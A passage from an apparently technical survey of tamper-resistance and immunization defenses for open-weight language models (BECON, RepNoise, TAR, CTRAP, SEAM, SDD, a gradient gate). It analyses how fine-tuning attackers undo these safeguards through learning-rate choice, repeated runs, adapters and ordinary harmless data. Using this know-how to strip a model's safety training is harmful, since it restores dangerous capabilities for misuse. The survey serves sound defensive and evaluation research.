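| Curvatures | Learning rate | Steps to halve the loss in the flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.01 | 0.1 | 347 |
| 1 and 0.01 | 1.9 | 19 |
| 0.01 and 0.0001 | 0.1 | 34,658 |
| 0.01 and 0.0001 | 190 | 19 |
| 100 and 0.01 | 0.019 | 1,824 |

Making the whole loss a hundred times flatter greatly slows an attacker who keeps the old learning rate, but it also makes rates up to 200 stable, so the attacker can raise the rate and finish in 19 steps again. Making only the steep direction steeper helps against ordinary gradient descent, because it forces the attacker to use a lower rate, but it fails against an optimizer that scales its step in each direction by the curvature. Newton's method would reach the minimum of any of these losses in one step, though computing it exactly for a large language model is impractical.

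*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about flat losses in general. Because they allow larger stable learning rates, they are unlikely to slow an attacker by themselves. The paper also measures how the learning rate affects the number of training steps needed to restore knowledge of dangerous biology to versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had lost it through various methods. For a method called ELM, this took 120 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, about 33 at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and 20 at $3 \times 10^{-5}$. The number fell less steeply than in the quadratic, but a sixfold difference is still large for a setting the attacker can change freely.

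The paper's method raises the steepest curvatures without changing the model's answers, and it slows training by people who aren't trying to get around it. But the paper also proves that an attacker who knows enough can restore fast training, with overhead that grows only linearly with the size of the model. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing convergence, including this one.

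### BECON: flat where the model starts

Nguyen and colleagues, some of whom also developed Antibody, point out a different weakness in the condition-number argument. The standard result is an upper bound on the remaining distance, so it guarantees the attacker at least a certain speed, whereas a defender needs a lower bound on that distance. In the quadratic, training finishes in a single step if $w_2$ starts at zero and the learning rate is 1, despite the condition number of 100.

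They derive a lower bound for gradient descent. When $\kappa > 2$ and the learning rate is neither extremely small nor unstable, each step satisfies

$$L_{t+1} - L^* \ \ge\ \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{\kappa}\right)^3 (L_t - L^*) - \left(\eta - \tfrac{1}{\kappa\sigma_{\max}}\right)\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)\|\nabla L_t\|^2$$

where $L_t$ is the harmful loss after $t$ steps and $L^*$ its minimum. The first term keeps most of the loss in place if $\kappa$ is large. The second subtracts an amount that grows with the learning rate and the size of the gradient. For training that starts in the flat direction of the quadratic, the bound guarantees that 95.0 percent of the loss remains after one step at a rate of 1 and 93.3 percent at 1.9. The true figures are 98.0 and 96.2.

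So the developer should want both a large condition number and a plateau, a region where the harmful gradient is small. Their method, BECON, minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{plateau}} + \lambda_2 \min_k \|g_k\|^2 - \lambda_3 \max_k \|g_k\|^2$$

The first term is the usual loss on safe answers. The plateau term is nearly the same as Booster's but gives more weight to the harmful examples whose loss would change most. The last two terms stand in for the condition number, because the full Hessian of a model with seven billion weights would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and computes the average gradient $g_k$ of each. It then raises the largest squared length among these gradients and lowers the smallest. Under a common approximation to the Hessian, and up to a constant, the largest squared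 length is a lower bound on the largest curvature, and the smallest is an upper bound on the smallest nonzero curvature.

The theory supports this only loosely. It assumes a bowl-shaped loss and plain gradient descent on the full dataset, and fine-tuning a language model meets neither assumption. The experiments use AdamW, which divides out much of the gradient's overall size, so small gradients should slow it less than the bound suggests. The objective's last term also works against its plateau term by enlarging some of the harmful gradients that the plateau term shrinks.

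BECON did well in the hosted setting, where Nguyen and colleagues kept the preparation, attack and test data separate. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful, and averaged the harmful scores over three runs:

| Method | Sentiment | News topics | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 36.3 | 34.6 | 23.9 |
| Vaccine | 44.2 | 39.7 | 23.6 |
| Lisa | 22.9 | 20.9 | 5.9 |
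| Booster | 14.3 | 15.9 | 9.1 |
| BECON | 11.2 | 13.6 | 3.7 |

Vaccine does not show its 2024 advantage in these results, and it does worse than ordinary safety training on two tasks. BECON also had the lowest score in five of six tests on two other models, and its lead over Booster was particularly large on Gemma2-9B.

The evidence that the defense needs both the condition-number terms and the plateau term is mixed. On the math task, the condition-number terms alone lowered Llama-2-7B's harmful score from 23.9 to 20.1, the plateau term alone lowered it to 10.4, and the two together lowered it to 3.7. On the sentiment task, however, the condition-number terms alone reached 12.5, close to the full method's 11.2. On the math task with Qwen3-4B, the condition-number terms alone scored 3.1, better than the full method's 4.8.

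### BECON against an attacker who chooses the settings

Nguyen and colleagues claim a wider scope than Vaccine or Booster. Their attacker may hold the released weights and control the hyperparameters, within a certain training budget. To test this, they fine-tuned immunized copies of Llama-2-7B on harmful data only, varying first the number of epochs and then the learning rate. The runs that varied the learning rate apparently lasted five epochs, since the two sets of results agree at that setting. These are some of the harmful scores:

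| Learning rate | Epochs | Vaccine | Booster | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 10 | 8.3 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 20 | 30.0 | 24.3 | 27.5 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 50 | 55.1 | 48.8 | 50.2 |
| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 5 | 35.6 | 34.5 | 34.3 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 5 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 47.9 |

Training at ten times the learning rate did about as much damage in 5 epochs as the original rate did in 50. The results matched to within about two and a half points for all three methods, as the quadratic would suggest. An attacker who can set the learning rate therefore gets a much larger effective budget without training for longer.

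After 100 epochs at the original rate, BECON's harmful score was 52.5. RepNoise and TAR, two defenses designed for released weights, also had harmful scores above 50. Nguyen and colleagues write that BECON "continues to resist" many of the attacks with 75 to 100 epochs, which is hard to reconcile with scores above 50. Their other description, that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it, fits the results much better.

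By the standard of the four conditions, BECON has weak resistance with a fairly small budget. Its harmful score before any attack was 0.7 percent, or about five of the 699 test prompts. The score rose to 1.0 percent, or about seven prompts, after 5 epochs at the original rate, and to about 24 prompts after 10 epochs. It is unclear how much of the early resistance comes from immunization, because these tests did not run the same attack on an ordinary safety-trained model. Most of the tests are also single runs.

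In another test, the attacker fine-tuned all the weights instead of training an adapter, and BECON's harmful score stayed below 6 percent. This shows that the defense doesn't depend on the attacker using an adapter. But the attack used only 100 harmful examples for at most five epochs, or about 35 steps at the batch size used elsewhere in the paper, so the test provides little evidence about longer attacks.

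Immunization preserved stability and trainability reasonably well. It barely changed Llama-2-7B's score on a test of general knowledge, from 45.7 to 45.1, but lowered its scores on tests of school science and common sense by about four points each. After harmless fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 84.1 to 88.5 percent on news topics and fell from 18.2 to 16.0 on math. Nguyen and colleagues compared only the final accuracies, so the results don't show whether harmless fine-tuning takes more steps on an immunized model.

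To test generalization, the BECON paper used attack data from a different source in the hosted setting, in which a tenth of the examples were harmful. BECON's scores stayed below 3 percent, compared with 11 to 16 percent for ordinary safety training. The paper acknowledges that protection may weaken when the harmful behavior is very different from what the developer prepared for.

BECON was also applied to a model trained to forget dangerous biology. After three epochs of retraining on the forgotten material, the version without BECON answered about 51 percent of the test questions correctly, while the version with BECON stayed at 26 percent, roughly the level of guessing. This is encouraging, but the attacker trained on samples from the same dataset the developer had used for the forgetting, at one fixed learning rate.

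The value of weak resistance depends on who enforces the training budget. A provider that runs the training can cap the epochs and the learning rate, and an immunized model may well hold up within those limits. After release, nobody enforces a cap, and an attacker whose first run fails can start again from the original weights with different settings. Rosati and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish accidental misuse, where slowing harmful training is useful, from deliberate attack. Someone who misuses a model accidentally, training for a few epochs at an ordinary learning rate, could benefit from immunization without knowing about it.

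## Tamper resistance for released weights

Protections at deployment are largely unavailable once the weights are public, so developers have to set a different margin of safety for open models, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes.

Like immunization, tamper-resistance methods prepare the model before release, but they target attackers who hold the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes removing safety training as far cheaper when weights are public, and irreversible. The irreversibility seems more important than the lower cost. Researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under 200 dollars of computing, but *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites a case where ten examples and less than 20 cents were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service. OpenAI could respond by filtering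 later uploads or withdrawing the tuned model, but nobody can do either for a model on an attacker's own disk.

The attacker can also keep trying for years, including with methods developed after release, so a safeguard for released weights has to withstand the attacker's best attempt.

### Refusing and not knowing

To remove a refusal, an attacker only has to get the model to output knowledge it already contains. If the model lacks the knowledge, the attacker needs training material on the subject to supply it or to recover whatever traces remain.

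Researchers measure knowledge with an exam instead of a harmful score, and a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may still pass a multiple-choice test in virology, and one that knows no virology may make up an answer instead of refusing.

### RepNoise: harmful text as noise

Representation noising, or RepNoise, changes the vectors that represent harmful text inside the model until they look like random noise. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes the aim as removing the information a harmful task needs, so that attackers have trouble restoring the model's ability to do that task even with the weights.

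In outline, the method minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}(\theta) - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}(\theta) + \alpha\, D\big(z_\theta,\ \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The first term preserves the answers the developer wants. The second uses gradient ascent to make harmful answers less likely. In the third, $z_\theta$ stands for the representations of harmful answers, and $D$ measures how far their distribution is from Gaussian noise. Suppose one entry of a vector is 3 when an answer names one chemical and −3 when it names another. Later layers can use that difference to continue the text. If the entry looks like a random draw around zero in both cases, later layers can't use it to tell the chemicals apart, and the attacker has to retrain the earlier layers too.

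The original paper, *Representation Noising* (2024), reports that the ascent term has to act on every layer, because the method otherwise removes less of the harmful information. The method also must not noise the question, because harmful and harmless training pairs can share one, and noising it would then give the model contradictory instructions.

RepNoise's protection may not last long. In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a RepNoise-protected Llama-2-7B on 500 harmful examples. The model's loss on harmful text started higher than an undefended model's but fell to about the same level within 400 steps. They attribute this to the model's general ability to learn, which RepNoise leaves intact. *CTRAP* proposes a competing defense, but other re-evaluations have also found RepNoise weak against stronger attacks.

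### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulates much longer attacks than Booster's single step. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, for example by making it forget a subject. The second phase then repeats a cycle. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, for 64 steps, measures how well the safeguard survived, and adjusts the original weights so that it would survive better. With $a(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack $a$, the objective is

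$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The attacks differ in their training data, and for knowledge removal the cycle runs 750 times. The retain term preserves ordinary ability. It adds the usual loss on harmless text to a penalty on changes in the model's representations of that text:

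$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2\big]$$

where $\theta_0$ is the model after the first phase.

Computing exactly how the starting weights affect the result of 64 training steps may not be feasible for a large model, so TAR uses an approximation. It writes the attacked weights as $\theta + \delta$ and treats the attack's change $\delta$ as fixed, which assumes that shifting the starting weights shifts the final weights by the same amount. This assumption can be very inaccurate. If the model has one weight, the harmful loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-4)^2$ and the learning rate is 0.1, shifting the starting weight by 1 shifts the final weight by $0.9^{64}$, or about 0.001. No starting weight would stop the attack in this example. TAR needs large models to have starting weights from which an attacker's training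 fails to produce a useful result, and experiments have to test whether they do.

The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ was crucial. For knowledge removal, Tamirisa and colleagues maximize entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Four options at 25 percent each have an entropy of 1.39, while one option at 97 percent and three at 1 percent have an entropy of 0.17. They chose entropy because, when they maximized the attacker's own loss instead, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply during the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the loss stayed low at later steps. With entropy, TAR eventually blocked the simulated attacker at every step.

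### The attackers TAR faced

Tamirisa and colleagues describe an attacker with unrestricted access to the weights but limited computing power, and give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit. They exclude attackers who could spend a significant share of the cost of the original training and attacks that use only prompts.

The main experiments apply TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measure the model's knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on expert subjects close to dangerous ones, where guessing scores 25 percent. They include 26 fine-tuning attacks in biosecurity and 24 each in chemical security and cybersecurity, although the caption of the results table gives 26 for all three. Attacks run for 500 steps by default. They vary the learning rate and its schedule, the optimizer, the batch size and the data, and include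 both full fine-tuning and adapters. All of them use supervised fine-tuning, so the results don't cover reinforcement learning or an attacker who writes a new objective.

| Accuracy (%) | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| TAR before attack | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| TAR after attack, average | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| RMU after attack, average | 64.9 | 46.0 | 42.2 |
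| General knowledge, undefended | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| General knowledge, TAR | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

RMU is an unlearning method that includes no training against attacks. It initially hid the knowledge about as well as TAR, but fine-tuning brought most of it back. TAR resisted fine-tuning far better on average, but it also lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 points. That loss would affect everyone who uses the model, including people who never fine-tune it.

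An average is also a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve. The biosecurity average of 35.2 percent would result if about 4 of the 26 attacks restored everything and the other 22 achieved nothing. The actual results were less clear-cut, but Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR's resistance varied against adapters and failed against some learning rates unlike those in its simulated attacks. An attacker can train with and without adapters, try several learning rates, and keep the best result.

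The TAR paper suggests that further work could easily fix these weaknesses, since changing the simulated attacks fixed particular ones. This may be optimistic, because a patch against a known attack doesn't show how many unknown ones remain. The paper also includes some test attacks because they had broken earlier versions of TAR. That made the tests harder, but it also means that the final method had already been adjusted to some of the attacks used to test it.

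The evidence that TAR protects refusals is much weaker. For these experiments, Tamirisa and colleagues simulated attacks that aimed to remove refusals, and replaced the entropy loss with a preference loss that favors refusing. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, harmful prompts succeeded an average of 63.9 percent of the time (61.7 in the paper's running text), compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 before any attack. A model that complies with nearly two thirds of harmful prompts has lost most of its safeguard, so TAR's claim to withstand hundreds of steps depends on the knowledge experiments.

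### Making harmful training destroy the model

Collapse traps take a different approach. They allow the attacker to train, but try to make harmful training ruin the model's general ability, so that the attacker ends up with a model too incompetent to misuse. CTRAP, from Yi and colleagues, trains the model to break down after harmful updates. SEAM, from Wang and colleagues, sets harmful and ordinary training against each other. Self-Degraded Defense (SDD), which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SDD*, does it with unusual training examples. They assume quite different attackers:

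| Method | Attacker it assumes | Attacks in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| CTRAP | A customer who uploads data to a fine-tuning service | Adapter training on 100 to 500 harmful examples, or on mixed data, for 20 epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ |
| SEAM | Someone who holds the weights, sets the learning rate and optimizer, and does supervised fine-tuning | 1,000 harmful examples and 250 steps by default, at learning rates from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2 \times 10^{-4}$; some runs used adapters or a different optimizer |
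| SDD | Someone who holds the weights and may use any data and any loss function | Fine-tuning on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples |

CTRAP makes no claim about released weights, although a developer could build the defense into a model before publishing it. SDD makes the broadest claim but does not test it against attackers who fine-tune with an unusual loss function.

CTRAP defines collapse as repeating one fixed token $e$, such as the word "error", whatever the preceding text. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the collapse loss is

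$$\ell_{\text{collapse}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(e \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

which is low when the model is nearly certain to write $e$ next. The developer then minimizes

$$\ell_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla\ell_{\text{harmful}}(\theta)\big)$$

The first term trains the released model to behave normally. The second simulates one step of harmful training and trains the model to collapse at the resulting weights. Booster simulates the same step, but is only meant to keep the harmful loss from falling.

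After training on 500 harmful examples, Gemma2-9B had a harmful score of 65.5 percent without a defense and 11.3 percent with CTRAP. In a sample answer, the CTRAP model starts a sentence and then keeps repeating "error". On harmless tasks, average accuracy stayed within a point of ordinary fine-tuning. CTRAP depends heavily on the size of the simulated step, $\alpha$. With 100 harmful examples, $\alpha = 0.1$ gave a harmful score of 2.2 percent, while a step ten times smaller gave 12.2 percent and one ten times larger gave 10.5 percent.

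Yi and colleagues' account of how the trap works is also inconsistent. They report that the collapse loss rises sharply during harmful training and take this as a sign of collapse, but by their own definition, a model that repeats "error" should have a low collapse loss. Perhaps they plotted a different quantity. The model's answers do show that it breaks down, but the plot doesn't support their explanation of why.

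### Setting the two gradients against each other

SEAM aims for something more general than one fixed token. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. A harmful training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the ordinary loss by approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_b \approx -\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b$$

If the gradients have lengths 2 and 3, the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, and $\eta = 0.1$, the ordinary loss falls by 0.3. If the cosine is −0.5, it rises by 0.3. SEAM trains the model to make the cosine negative, so that each step toward harmful answers is also a step away from competence. Leaving out a logarithm that softens the first term, it minimizes

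$$-\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}(\theta) + \beta\cos(g_a, g_b)$$

The first term raises the harmful loss, which forces the attacker to take more steps and so do more damage to the model. The second term trains the model to refuse. Computing the third term's gradient exactly would require second derivatives, so SEAM estimates it from how $g_a$ and $g_b$ change when the weights move slightly. When Wang and colleagues removed the third term, attacks no longer reduced the model's general ability.

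In one experiment, the trap was built from seven categories of harm and attacked with the other seven. The general score is an average over four standard tests.

| Learning rate | Harmful score, undefended | General score, undefended | Harmful score, SEAM | General score, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
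| $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

High learning rates usually favor the attacker, but here they ruined the model, and the weakest attack was the most successful. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmful score exceeds 10 percent and its general score exceeds 30, and they report that no attack in their main series met both conditions. The weakest attack in this table narrowly meets both, and it left the model's general ability almost unchanged.

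A trap like this could also catch honest users, such as a poison control center. Wang and colleagues partly tested this by fine-tuning the SEAM model on 2,000 harmless questions that sound dangerous. Wrong refusals fell from 16 to 8 percent, the model still refused 98 percent of unsafe questions, and its general score rose slightly. These results are reassuring, but the test didn't cover users who legitimately need answers to dangerous questions.

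An attacker who chooses the training objective is harder to stop. The attacker can add a term that rewards ordinary competence, and unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, some small step lowers both losses at once. Wang and colleagues tried a version of this attack and report that SEAM withstood it. They leave to future work attacks that pursue a specific harmful task while preserving the model's abilities, though these are arguably the attacks a serious attacker would use.

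A collapsed model is reportedly extremely hard to restore, but an attacker who kept a copy of the original weights loses only one training run.

### Coffee recipes for dangerous questions

In SDD, Chen and colleagues pair each harmful question with a good answer to an unrelated question, so a request for help with a crime might get instructions for making coffee. A filter checks that the answer isn't accidentally relevant. The developer then fine-tunes the model on about 8,000 of these pairs, with no simulated attack or special loss. An attacker who trains the model to answer harmful questions must make the unrelated answers less likely, and SDD assumes that this damages the model's ability to write good answers in general.

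The argument has a gap, because making coffee instructions less likely as an answer to a question about crime doesn't have to make them less likely as an answer to a question about coffee. Chen and colleagues prove that general ability can fall, but their proof covers only a simplified model under some settings of its parameters. Whether general ability falls in a real language model depends on how much the two kinds of answer have in common.

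Llama2-7B-Chat with SDD scored 47.0 percent on a test of general knowledge. Its score rose to 49.1 percent after harmless fine-tuning and fell to 29.3 percent after harmful fine-tuning, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The paper doesn't report the undefended model's score after the same attack alongside these, so it's unclear how much of the drop is due to SDD. After training on 100 harmful examples, the undefended model gave answers with the worst possible harm rating 80 percent of the time, compared with zero percent for the model with SDD. This measure excludes answers that are harmful to a lesser degree. With SDD, the version of Llama2-7B without chat training had a rate of 15.1 percent before the attack and 18.1 percent after it.

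SDD also makes the released model oddly change the subject when it should refuse. Chen and colleagues tested a variant that refuses before changing the subject and found similar protection.

### A gate in a partly locked model

All these methods leave every weight open to change. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study a release that opens most weights but locks a small safety component. Their Unidirectional Safety Gate lets text pass forward through the model as usual but stops gradients from harmful examples flowing back to the layers that would learn from them.

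The gate sits after the last of the model's main layers. Let the row vector $h$ be the representation of a token at that point. A "cubic layer" multiplies it by a number that depends on $h$ itself, and an "inverse adapter" undoes the multiplication:

$$y = (hWh^\top)\,h, \qquad h = y\,(yWy^\top)^{-1/3}$$

The developer computes the fixed matrix $W$ from harmful examples so that $hW$ is close to zero for those examples. Suppose harmful text gives vectors along the first of two directions, and $W$ keeps only the second. For a safe vector (1, 2), the multiplier is 4, the cubic layer produces (4, 8), and the adapter recovers (1, 2). For a harmful vector (2, 0), $hW$ is zero. Every term in the cubic layer's gradient contains $hW$, so the gradient passed back through the layer is also zero.

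But the adapter undermines this explanation. Wherever it recovers $h$ exactly, the two parts together leave the vector unchanged, and by the chain rule they also leave the gradient unchanged. At (2, 0) itself, recovery is impossible because the multiplier is zero. What does the blocking in the working version is an explicit rule:

$$\text{set the gradient to zero if}\quad \frac{\|hW\|}{\|h\|} \le \tau$$

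This rule specifies how to compute gradients and doesn't affect the model's answers. On an attacker's machine, the attacker's own software computes the gradients, so the defense depends on whatever enforces the rule.

Huang and colleagues assume that the adapter stays locked. They mention freezing it, encrypting it and entangling it with the rest of the model, but they don't test any of these methods against someone trying to remove it. Their most concrete proposal, which they describe as a preliminary feasibility check, is to train a single block that performs both the adapter's function and the computation after it, so that there is no separate part to delete. Their threat model gives the attacker control over the data, optimizer and training code for the open weights. It excludes deleting, bypassing, replacing or retraining the locked part because, they argue, this would take far more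 resources than ordinary fine-tuning, though they don't measure how much more. They also limit the attacker to supervised fine-tuning with about 100 harmful examples on one GPU.

The experiment shows that the rule works when someone enforces it on examples the developer has already used. Without a defense, harmful training on one dataset raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 1 to 74 percent. With the gate, the rate stayed at exactly 1 percent, and it did not change in any of the six combinations of model and dataset. However, the attacker trained on harmful examples that the developer had used to build the gate or set $\tau$, and the threshold was high enough to block all of them. No gradient reached the layers the attacker was training, so the model could not learn from the examples.

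On the hardest dataset, the same threshold also blocked 21 percent of safe examples for one model and 31 percent for the other, so an honest user would lose part of their training data. Unfamiliar harmful examples tended to fall closer to the blocked region than safe ones did, but Huang and colleagues don't report how harmful a model becomes after training on them.

The gate can also fail while the lock holds, because the open layers before it determine which vectors reach it. Huang and colleagues continued training one model on harmless data that differed from the data they had used to set the threshold. At the learning rate of their main tests, the gate still blocked all the harmful reference examples but now let only 59 percent of safe ones through. At a learning rate 7.5 times higher, it blocked none of the harmful examples, although the gate itself was unchanged.

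## What happens when the attacker sets the hyperparameters

Most of the evidence so far comes from people testing their own defenses. They picked the attacker's learning rate, number of steps and training software, and often ran each attack only once. An attacker who holds the weights makes all these choices and can change them after a failed run. Two independent evaluations show how much these choices affect the results.

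*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) re-tested the models that the developers of RepNoise and TAR had released. RepNoise tries to turn the model's representations of harmful text into noise, and TAR trains the model against simulated attacks. To check the developers' claims, Qi and colleagues mostly used attacks that the original papers claimed to stop. For TAR, they tested the version that removes biosecurity knowledge. They left out the version that protects refusals because its reported benefit was marginal.

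### The same attack, run five times

The RepNoise paper reported that the defended model still refused over 90 percent of harmful test questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Its code always presented the examples in the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues kept the released model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack.

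Qi and colleagues could reproduce the published results by turning the shuffling off. Those results fell within the range of the five shuffled runs, but at least one of those runs gave a worse result.

TAR had the same problem. Its developers reported that two attacks recovered no biosecurity knowledge and that a third raised accuracy to about 45 percent on an exam where guessing scores 25 percent. When Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times, the best run of each exceeded 60 percent, close to the model's score before TAR.

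If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each run, the chance of at least one success in $k$ runs is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

For example, if $p$ is 0.2, a developer who runs the attack once has an 80 percent chance of seeing it fail. An attacker who runs it five times has a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and ten runs raise this to 89 percent. Such a defense still has some value, since the attacker needs five runs on average instead of one. But fine-tuning is cheap compared with building a model, so paying for five runs is not much of an obstacle.

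### Software, schedules and the format of a question

Qi and colleagues also replaced the custom training code from the two original papers with a widely used training program. With this program, the RepNoise model was as vulnerable as the undefended one, and the attacks on TAR became more consistent. The program also differed from the custom code in small ways, such as which tokens counted toward the loss. A developer's report of resistance to an attack therefore applies to one implementation of that attack.

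Qi and colleagues also tested the attack on TAR after changing only how the learning rate varied during a run. The original attack gave erratic results and sometimes failed, while the modified one recovered most of the lost accuracy every time. TAR's training curves show extremely large gradients in the first few steps of the original attack, and Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting jumps in the weights damaged the model. If so, TAR protects the model largely by making the start of training unstable, and an attacker who keeps training stable avoids most of the protection.

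The TAR paper had already reported that training an adapter largely broke the defense, and Qi and colleagues confirmed this. In the version of the paper Qi and colleagues examined, only two of the 28 test attacks used adapters, so adapter attacks made up about 7 percent of the average the paper reported as its main result. Twenty of the 28 were variations of the same fine-tuning approach on the same dataset. A developer could improve such an average by adding more attacks that fail.

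Small changes to the exam also affected the score. The standard procedure gives the model a multiple-choice question as plain text and checks which of the letters A to D has the highest probability as the next token. On this procedure, the first TAR model that Qi and colleagues tested scored about as well as guessing. They then put the same questions in the chat format that the underlying model normally uses, and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers. Accuracy rose above 45 percent without any change to the weights, so the model had retained much more biosecurity knowledge than the standard procedure showed.

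### Knowledge that harmless data can bring back

Training a model on data that contains nothing about a subject shouldn't teach it that subject. If the model's performance on the subject recovers anyway, the information was probably still in the model. Qi and colleagues used this to test whether the two defenses remove harmful information.

A model defended with RepNoise largely regained its willingness and ability to answer harmful questions after training on 100 harmless examples. Qi and colleagues tried two such datasets, one that gave the model a different persona and one made up of ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had selected.

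TAR's biosecurity score also largely recovered when Qi and colleagues trained the model on its retain set, the data whose content TAR is supposed to preserve. This evidence is a little weaker because some of the recovery may come from relearning biology in that data. TAR's developers have said that their first retain set contained a good deal of biology by mistake, and Qi and colleagues describe the data in their test as the original retain set.

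### What the developers changed

Qi and colleagues contacted both teams to confirm that they had re-implemented the defenses correctly, and members of both teams commented on the manuscript. RepNoise's developers had already acknowledged in their original paper that high learning rates could break the defense.

Independently of these tests, TAR's developers released a new model to correct a mistake in their training data. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) report in a longer version of *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that they had already finished testing the first model when the new one came out. The developers explained that the biology in the retain set had kept the first model from forgetting properly, and they asked Qi and colleagues to report results for the corrected model by default. Changing the question format no longer revealed hidden knowledge in the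 corrected model, but the repeated attacks exceeded 60 percent on it.

It also had side effects, which Qi and colleagues measured on a wider range of tests than the TAR paper had used:

| Measure | No defense | First TAR model | Corrected TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (% correct) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School math (% correct) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming (% correct) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
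| SORRY-Bench harmful requests (% answered) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI harmful requests (% answered) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |
| Perplexity of answers to harmless biology questions | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

With TAR, the model lost about ten points on the multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which the TAR paper used to measure general ability. It lost much more on the math and programming tests, where it had to write out an answer and often produced nonsense. Both TAR models also answered more harmful requests than the undefended model did, possibly because TAR's training made them forget some of their earlier refusal training.

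The last row of the table gives the perplexity of answers to 100 questions such as "What is microbiology?". Perplexity measures how hard a text is for another language model, here GPT-2, to predict. A perplexity of 4 means that predicting each token was, on average, as hard as choosing among four equally likely tokens. The jump to 16.4 suggests that the corrected model often writes garbled answers to basic biology questions.

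The claims for TAR have also become narrower. Qi and colleagues quote a claim that TAR resists attacks of up to 5,000 steps and was tested against 28 attacks. In the current version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" and describe up to 26 attacks. The new claim is easier to defend, but it still doesn't cover the adapter attacks, which fall within the paper's own threat model.

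### Fifteen minutes with common tools

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims as makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. A buyer can judge whether the safe is good enough for a particular building, and a tester knows what would count as a failure.

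A comparable claim for a language model might be that it still refuses harmful requests after up to 500 steps of supervised fine-tuning, with or without an adapter, at any learning rate that leaves it usable, in the worst of ten runs. One successful adapter attack within those limits would refute it. A claim that safeguards are "tamper-resistant" is much harder to refute, because the developer can always say that a successful attack was outside the intended scope.

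The comparison is limited, though, because someone with a copy of a model's weights can take as long as they like, whereas a fifteen-minute rating is useful against a burglar who has to worry about alarms and guards.

### Forty attempts per attack

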